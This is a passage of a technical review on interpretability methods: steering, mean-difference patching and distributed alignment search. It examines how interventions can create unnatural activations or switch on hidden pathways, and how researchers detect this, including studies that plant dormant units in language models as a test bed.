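Steering has a similar problem. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. The proofs cover random vectors and vectors calculated as a difference of means. Even a vector designed to reproduce a natural activation at one token doesn't reproduce one at the next. The theorems don't show that steered activations are far from natural ones, though. Each prompt produces a single point in a continuous space, so almost any change, however small, misses all of those points.

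*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which moving activations outside the set the network reaches by itself did affect the output. The researchers tried to steer a model towards predicting a particular distribution of numbers. The activations for distributions with means between 300 and 700 lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve took the predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

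### Divergence that later layers ignore

A divergence is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. For example, if the next step uses only the sum h₁ + h₂, then adding 3 to h₁ and subtracting 3 from h₂ has no effect, even if no natural activation has those values. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space of a function ψ, over a set of activations X, as all the changes v for which

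ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

The function ψ could be a single matrix multiplication or all the layers after the edit.

In another of their examples, two parts of an activation rise and fall together, but later layers use only the sign of the second part. If the parts are always (1, 1) or (5, 5), copying the second part of (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally. The output doesn't change because the second part is still positive.

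Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. In the example with the sum, the edit is harmless if the claim is about what the next step computes, because the sum is the same, but not if it is about how much h₁ contributes, because that contribution has gone up by 3. A researcher may make such an edit on purpose, to test whether changes along a direction have no effect on what the network computes next.

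Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant behavioural change. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. A dormant behavioural change has no visible effect in the contexts a researcher tests but changes the output in others.

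### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how a hidden pathway can produce the expected answer. An activation h has four entries, which feed into three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. The network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B if it is zero. Each class has two natural activations.

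The average class-A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B activation is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Their difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). In mean-difference patching, the researcher adds this vector to each class-B activation to see whether the network changes its answer from B to A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
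| Class A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both class-B activations to A, but in case 1 the score comes entirely from unit 3. This unit is inactive on all four natural activations, so the network never uses it to recognise class A.

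Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the patch crosses the decision boundary only through a hidden pathway is true only of case 1. In case 2, the score comes from unit 1, which is also active for one of the natural class-A activations. The problem with case 2 is instead that its fourth entry is 0.5, whereas this entry is always 0 in class A. If it were 0, unit 1 would also be 0, and the network would still answer B.

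Both problems come from averaging. The fourth entry is 0 in one class-B activation and 1 in the other, so its average is 0.5, which matches neither. Subtracting 0.5 leaves −0.5 in case 1 and 0.5 in case 2, rather than the 0 found in class A.

The experiment supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the network. It doesn't show how the network normally distinguishes A from B.

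Unnatural activations can mislead even without switching on a silent unit. Take a network that decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄,

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only the second entry from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. A researcher could easily conclude that h₂ carries the decision. In ordinary operation, however, h₁ and h₂ cancel, and h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Partial cancellation does occur, as the studies of self-repair found.

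### What the projection check shows

To confirm that divergence caused the flips in the ReLU network, Grant and colleagues project each patched activation onto the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations and rerun the later computation. These averages have the form (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1. Both patched activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, so neither flip occurs after projection.

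This is weaker evidence than it seems. The projected point is exactly halfway between the two natural class-A activations, and the network assigns it to class B. At every other point on the line between them, the score is positive (for example, 0.05 at t = 0.6 and 0.1 at t = 0.4), so the network assigns class A. The flips disappear because the projection happens to land on the one exception.

A failed projection doesn't prove that the original patch used a hidden pathway, because case 2 also fails the check even though unit 3 stays silent throughout. Case 2 does have a real problem, since the flip depends on an unnatural fourth entry, but a researcher couldn't tell from the result which of the two problems she had found.

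She can look for a hidden pathway more directly by checking which units are active, as Grant and colleagues also suggest. Unit 3 is active in the patched run of case 1 but in no natural run. If she sets it back to 0, the score in case 1 drops from 0.5 to 0, while the score in case 2 stays at 0.25. This shows that the hidden pathway in case 1 runs through unit 3 and that case 2 doesn't use it.

It is harder to show that a large model never reaches a state by itself, because a unit that is silent on a few thousand recorded prompts may be active on others. The researcher would also have to look for units that are each active in normal use but in an unusual combination.

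### Changes that appear only in other contexts

Grant and colleagues extend the same network to show how a patch can look safe in one context and fail in another. The network now has a third class, C, and receives a number k that represents the context. It chooses the class with the highest score, with ties going to the first:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + k − 1

In the patched run of case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and k − 0.5 for C. The network answers A when k is 0, as the researcher intended, but it answers C when k is above 0.75.

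On natural activations, unit 3 is always 0, so the score for C is k − 1, and the network can't answer C unless k is above 1.25. At k = 1, the unpatched network therefore never answers C, but the patched one does. A researcher who tested only at k = 0 would not see this difference.

Nobody can rule out such changes completely, because that would require testing every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in several contexts. These precautions matter especially for edits meant to stay in place, since the model will then run in contexts the researcher didn't choose.

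They also propose a test for whether a divergence is harmless. The researcher finds the natural activations of the intended class closest to the edited activation and fits a flat surface through them using principal component analysis. She splits the edited activation into its projection onto this surface and the remainder, v, then adds v to a range of natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance, she classifies the divergence as harmless.

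In the ReLU network, the remainder is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) in case 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) in case 2. Adding the case 1 remainder to the second class-A activation raises its score from 0.5 to 1. Adding the case 2 remainder to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 1) raises its score from 0 to 0.25, which changes the answer to A. With a tolerance below 0.25, the researcher would classify both divergences as harmful. She would be right that the network responds to the fourth entry, but the test doesn't distinguish the answer change caused through a silent unit from the one caused through an ordinary unit.

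The test can also miss a dormant change if the evaluation set lacks the context that reveals it. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no principled way to classify harmful divergence for any given claim.

### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

Some interventions are learned, and researchers can change the training to discourage divergence. DAS learns a change of coordinates so that swapping some of the new coordinates between two runs produces the output a hypothesis predicts. The usual training objective depends only on this output, so a swap can score well even if it creates very unnatural activations.

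The counterfactual latent (CL) loss adds a penalty for this. Suppose that a successful swap should produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs where the variables really do have these values, and averages them to get a target, h_CL. For a patched activation ĥ, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

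The first term increases with the distance from the target, and the second rewards ĥ for pointing in the same direction. Training minimises

L_total = L_DAS + ε·L_CL,

where ε sets the strength of the penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the coordinates, so the patched activations become more natural because the method swaps different directions.

Grant and colleagues tested a modified CL loss that applies the penalty only within the subspaces that carry the hypothesised variables. They used a small network with ten classes, whose inputs were simulated activations with two features that determined the class and 16 entries of random noise. They trained one set of alignments using only the output and another using only the CL loss.

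| Training objective | Earth Mover's Distance | Accuracy of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The CL loss reduced the distance by almost four-fifths without lowering accuracy, the share of interventions that produced the predicted output. A researcher who measured only accuracy would judge the two alignments equally good.

The CL alignments also worked better on classes left out of their training. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on these classes was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy. However, the runs used three training objectives, so part of this relationship may reflect the choice of objective rather than the distance itself.

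Before Grant and colleagues modified the loss, they added the original version to Boundless DAS in the model with 7 billion weights. With small values of ε, the distance fell while accuracy stayed the same or possibly improved. Because the task used continuous values, few natural examples in the dataset had exactly the right combination. The researchers had to create an input for each intervention to get a suitable target.

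Shorter distances between clean and patched activations are useful because Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that large differences allow larger interactions. But Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of a hidden pathway without eliminating it. The loss penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they tested the modified version only in simple artificial settings.

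The target may also be poor, because an average of natural activations isn't always natural, as mean ablation shows. In the ReLU network, the average class-A activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. The researcher also chooses which activations to average based on her hypothesis about the variables, so if the hypothesis is wrong, she may pull the patched activations towards the wrong natural states.

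*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) avoids the need for matching examples by training a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on recorded activations. Researchers can use it to move a steered activation closer to natural ones. This correction also changes the intervention, so they still need to check that the corrected activation contains the change they meant to make.

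### Checking distances in practice

A researcher can also leave her intervention as it is and measure how unusual each patched activation is. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, includes such a check in a software library for studying reward models. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same component's activations on unaltered inputs.

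This distance accounts for how the entries vary together. Suppose two entries each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but D is about 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second, because the entries rarely have opposite signs.

The library flags a patched activation as divergent if D is above 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score for a set of patches is

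reliability = 1 − (number of pernicious patches) / (number of components),

and the library warns the user if this is below 0.7.

A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, since about 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It makes much less sense for a long vector, because D² adds up deviations in every direction, so its average over natural activations equals the number of entries. The table shows how often a natural activation would exceed the threshold if activations were normally distributed.

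| Entries in the activation | Share of natural activations with D > 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 4,096 | Practically all |

The activations in one of the models Nadaf studied have 4,096 entries, so a typical natural value of D would be about 64. Unless D is rescaled, which Nadaf doesn't mention, the check would flag almost everything. The labels would then depend only on the size of the effect, so any patch that changed the reward by 10% or more would count as pernicious. In a model with 64 components, 20 important ones would be enough to bring the reliability below 0.7, even if every patch worked through the model's normal mechanism.

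The covariance is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, it contains more than 8 million separate values, and the researcher needs more than 4,096 activations to invert it in the ordinary way. Nadaf's experiments used about 695 pairs of answers per model, and 1,390 answers wouldn't be enough. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis check for unfamiliar requests performed poorly when its covariance was estimated from 60 examples, and proposes estimators that work better with small samples.

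Even with a well-chosen threshold, the size of the effect doesn't show whether a divergence is harmful. A large effect may come from a slightly unusual activation acting through the ordinary mechanism, and a dormant change may be present even when the effect is small. Nadaf reports no experiments with the check. Grant and colleagues measured how often activations diverge, not how often this produces a false result, though Nadaf's paper cites them as showing that a significant share of large patching effects are spurious.

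A better threshold comes from natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. For example, if 99% of these held-out activations have a distance below 70, the researcher can flag patched activations with a distance above 70. The held-out activations should come from the class or variable values that the patch is supposed to produce, because an activation may be typical of the model overall but unlike any in that class.

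*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares how much interventions in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, changed the direction and length of activations with natural variability and with the changes at a control position. It concludes that the interventions stayed within the natural distribution. This is a useful check against large disturbances, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because an activation can have an ordinary length and a fairly typical direction and still contain a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

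A distance measured only at the point of intervention can also miss an unusual state, because a whole vector copied from an ordinary prompt will usually pass even when its combination with the rest of the run is unusual. The researcher should therefore also record later activations in the patched run. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested distance checks on models with planted hidden pathways and found that several distances measured at the point of intervention were poor at identifying successes that depended on those pathways.

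## Subspaces found by optimisation and right answers by the wrong route

Researchers change one piece of the information in an activation vector, without changing the rest, by patching a subspace, a set of directions in activation space that may each involve many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace through training. This allows very precise interventions, but the search may find a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

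### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS. They illustrate it with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Each unit mixes both inputs, because the weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees. A researcher applies DAS in five steps:

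1. She writes down an algorithm that could solve the task. Here, the variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true if both are 1.
2. She changes the coordinates by multiplying the activation vector h by a rotation matrix R, which gives z = Rh. She assigns some coordinates of z to each variable and leaves the rest for everything else.
3. She runs the network on a base input and a source input. To swap V₁, she copies its coordinates from the source's z into the base's z, rotates the result back with R⁻¹, and lets the later layers run.
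4. She works out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's outputs closer to these predictions, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. She measures the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps whose output matches the prediction.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping V₁ changes the algorithm's output to true. In the network, h is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying only h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still outputs false. But if R undoes the 20-degree rotation, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying the first one from the source gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) after reversing R, and the network outputs true. With this rotation, the IIA is 100%.

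Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. It had to answer "true" if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they matched in only one. They hypothesised that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With DAS, the IIA reached 100% in the first layer. The best score from a search over groups of whole neurons was 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

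A subspace can have a perfect IIA even when the researcher has misnamed the variable it holds. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But when Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside that subspace, they could split it into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97–98%, so the subspace apparently held the two words rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality network did no better than guessing, which supports the claim that this network represents whether a pair matches.

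### Why training an intervention weakens its success as evidence

In ordinary patching, the researcher picks a component and tests whether patching it changes the model's answer. In DAS, gradient descent searches a huge number of directions for one that changes the answer as predicted. A high score therefore shows that such a direction exists, which may be unsurprising in a large enough space.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks that performed the equality task at chance. Training the rotation didn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but it also shows that a score needs to be compared with that of a random network of the same size.

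They reported their IIA on the same swaps they used to train the rotation. Later studies such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) test on held-out swaps, which protects against a direction that works only for particular examples. That study also trains DAS separately for several subspace sizes and keeps the best. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the subspace size during training. Both procedures give the search more freedom, so a comparison with a random network is fair only if the search on that network has the same freedom.

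Testing on held-out swaps can't rule out a direction that reliably produces the right answer through a route the network never uses. A low score can be more informative than a high one, because the search failed despite having so many possible subspaces to choose from. However, the subspace may have been too small, or the training may have gone wrong.

### How a patch can use an idle direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch along a single direction can use such a route. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three units, and outputs y:

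h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input, but nothing downstream uses it, so it is disconnected. Unit h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose prompt A has x = 1 and prompt B has x = −1, and a researcher studies only the plane formed by h₁ and h₂. In this plane, A is the point (1, 0) and B is (−1, 0). She patches from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. In general, patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

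h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Here v·h_A is 1/√2 and v·h_B is −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (1, 1), and the patched point is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The dormant unit now has the value 1, and the output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for input A.

| Patched from A into B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
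| h₁ only | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| h₂ only | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h₃ only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal patch works because h₁ differs between the prompts and h₂ can change the output, though neither unit does both. Patching the whole plane has no effect because it also moves the activation along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, and this lowers the output by as much as moving along the first diagonal raises it.

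The neuron activations in a transformer's MLP can change in many ways without affecting anything later in the model. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers. Its nullspace, the set of directions in activation space that have no effect on the output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the total.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find where GPT-2 small stores which name comes first in the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and the name movers read it from there. The layer 8 MLP lies between these heads and the name movers, but earlier researchers had found that it contributes little. The second column below shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on average. At 100%, the two names would have equal logits on average.

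| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

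Patching the single direction in the MLP had a large effect on the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. Removing the direction's nullspace part, which can't affect the output by itself, eliminated most of the direction's effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

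The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The residual stream is less prone to the problem because every earlier component at that position has to write to it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch.

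Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens when researchers edit facts. The editing method ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that a model gives, say, "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edit was approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction, and this intervention had almost no effect without its nullspace part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

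### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate a variable that it has actually created. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can lie partly in the nullspace. They regard the supposed illusions as facts about the geometry of the network's activations.

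They also argue that the nullspace test can reject the correct direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But the output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so part of the h₃ direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), lies in the nullspace. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder from A into B changes the output by 0.4 instead of 2. The same calculation for the diagonal gives 0.8, so the misleading direction scores higher on the test than the correct one.

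This calculation leaves the remainder shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues write that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. Rescaling restores the full change of 2 for both directions, so the test no longer rejects h₃, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse. The test still can't distinguish h₃ from the diagonal, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

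A larger part of the dispute is about real models. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with about 85% in their own study of the language model Alpaca. They also object to measuring the drop in logit difference, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of that difference without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three that each removed half of the logit difference would together reliably change the answer.

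When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Both groups therefore agree that this MLP carries little information about the names' positions. The MLP direction is a better example of a trained patch having a substantial effect in a component that the task hardly uses than of a researcher being misled, because anyone who judged the direction by its IIA would have rejected it.

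The experiment on facts flipped many more answers, but Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Each may do no more than return the source prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work on other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the sentences about Mary and John, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions with new names, objects and sentence templates.

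### Flexible maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally maps h to z with a rotation, but the map could be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can perfectly align any network with any algorithm for the task.

The proof needs some assumptions, which the paper describes as relatively weak. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different hidden activations (input-injectivity) and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation (output-surjectivity). Roughly, the first assumption lets the map work out the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The second guarantees that, after a swap, some activation makes the later layers give the predicted answer. The map can then do the computation that the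 network was supposed to do.

Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. They also succeeded in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. In the equality network, rotations fitted the first layer much better than the later ones, but this difference disappeared with more flexible maps.

The proof doesn't apply to DAS with a rotation, so it doesn't undermine Geiger and colleagues' results directly. But a researcher who allows only rotations assumes that the network encodes its variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't encoded that way. If she allows curved maps to find those concepts, even a perfect score may show nothing. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They did find that the map needed for a perfect IIA became simpler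 as training progressed, so its complexity may be informative even when the score isn't.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the model's own mechanism, so methods for identifying those interventions are hard to test. In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen solve this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small (124 million weights), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

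They used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to an MLP in a later layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore 0 on all of them, and the model's answers don't change, but an intervention that pushes u·x above b switches the unit on. Half of the units read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, and half read directions in which they hardly vary.

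The 24 units in each setup affect the output in one of four ways:

- **Silent.** New units write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijack.** The units drive one existing neuron harder than usual.
- **Distributed.** They drive 64 existing neurons harder than usual.
- **In-range.** They drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

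For each intervention, Liu and Chen compared the outputs with the pathways on and off. If the intervention produced the expected answer only with the pathways on, it was a success by the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 setups. These included full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, some at several times their normal strength.

### Distance checks and chance

Liu and Chen score each detection method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score from the bracket study. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, and guessing again gives 0.5. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 1 and 4 from the natural activations, and two genuine ones have distances of 3 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in only one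 of the four possible pairs (4 against 3), so the AUROC is 0.25.

Two common checks measure distance at the point of intervention, one to the nearest natural activation and the other to a flat surface fitted through the nearest 30. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the verb task, neither check scored above 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance and Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence did well in some setups and badly in others.

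Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The exact scores therefore depend on how strong they made the pathways and on the mix of interventions they used.

The distance checks looked much better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and asked which of all the interventions got more than half of their decision from a planted pathway. The nearest-neighbour check then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. A researcher who tested the check only this way could easily trust it to identify which *successful* interventions to believe, which is what she mostly needs to know but is not what this test measures.

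### Clamping the later neurons

In the ReLU network from the previous section, setting a normally silent unit back to 0 showed whether the answer depended on it. Liu and Chen's Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC) method applies a similar intervention to all the later MLP neurons they examine at the final token.

They first record each neuron's range on natural prompts, separately for each answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at either end. If an intervention makes the model answer "she", they rerun it and clamp each later neuron to its range for "she". They work layer by layer, so that later layers respond to the clamped values. The score is

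HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / M,

where LD is the logit difference after the intervention, LD_clamped is the logit difference with the neurons clamped, and M is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. For example, if the intervention gives 3, clamping lowers this to −0.6, and M is 3, then HPC is 3.6/3 = 1.2. So activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical decision's worth of evidence for the answer.

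The table gives AUROCs for the gender task. The "visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed ones, which push individual units out of their natural range.

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
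| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on visible pathways. It did much worse on in-range pathways, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, because no single neuron in them does anything unusual. To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen also moved each layer's activations onto a surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural ones before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen. On the gender task in Qwen, nothing they tried was reliably better than chance.

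The high scores on visible pathways are partly due to how Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong. Their test was nearly the same as clamping a silent unit, which switches the unit off because its natural range is just 0. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check. The scores in GPT-2 are also less stable than they appear in the table. When Liu and Chen pooled the results of all the setups on the gender task, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. Rerunning one setup on different hardware changed its score from 0.86 to 0.76.

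### DAS and the planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways. The table shows the percentage of successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Verbs, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% |
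| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of the successes ran mainly through visible pathways. In GPT-2 small, DAS also had a success rate of around 90%, so a researcher who looked only at this would have thought she had found the model's own gender direction. On the verb task, where the natural signal is strong, DAS in GPT-2 mostly used the model's own mechanism. Training therefore seems to find whichever route changes the answer more easily, and a hidden pathway is a problem mainly when it is easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

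Liu and Chen greatly reduced the problem in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to the training objective for later MLP activations that were far from natural activations with the intended answer. On the gender task, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the share of successes that ran mainly through visible pathways fell from almost all to under 5%. The penalty applies to later activations that the edit affects, whereas Grant and colleagues' CL loss applies to the edited activation itself.

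The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS, in which the search has to avoid the directions most likely to carry the natural signal: the 32 main directions of variation and the direction that DAS finds in the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2, restricted DAS succeeded on 12–26% of examples with visible pathways, and every success ran mainly through them. With the penalty, it succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still depended on the pathways.

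### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models to see whether interventions use hidden pathways that nobody planted. They measured the share of successes with an HPC above 1, and included a third task, the sentences about Mary and John. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in the main runs on Qwen.

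Restricted DAS didn't show a problem in Pythia-6.9B either. When it had to avoid only the ordinary DAS direction and one main direction of variation, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The natural signal probably extends well beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues argued, so success outside the obvious subspace doesn't have to come from a hidden pathway.

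Restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B gave different results. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) had an HPC above 1 when the search avoided one main direction, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when it avoided four. When it avoided 32, only 2 of 55 did. All of these cases came from the final token at layer 20, where ordinary DAS had just 2 in 808. The neurons involved in these restricted cases are active in normal use, but the intervention drove them outside their natural range.

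Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't check them against a known answer. Later layers may respond to the clamping itself, as they do to an ablation, which could make the answer seem to depend on the clamped neurons more than it did. Liu and Chen also trained each version of restricted DAS with only three random seeds at each site, so each percentage comes from at most three trained directions, and the evidence is narrower than 154 successes might suggest. The results for one and four excluded directions are so similar that the searches may have found nearly the same directions.

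### What planted pathways can say about natural ones

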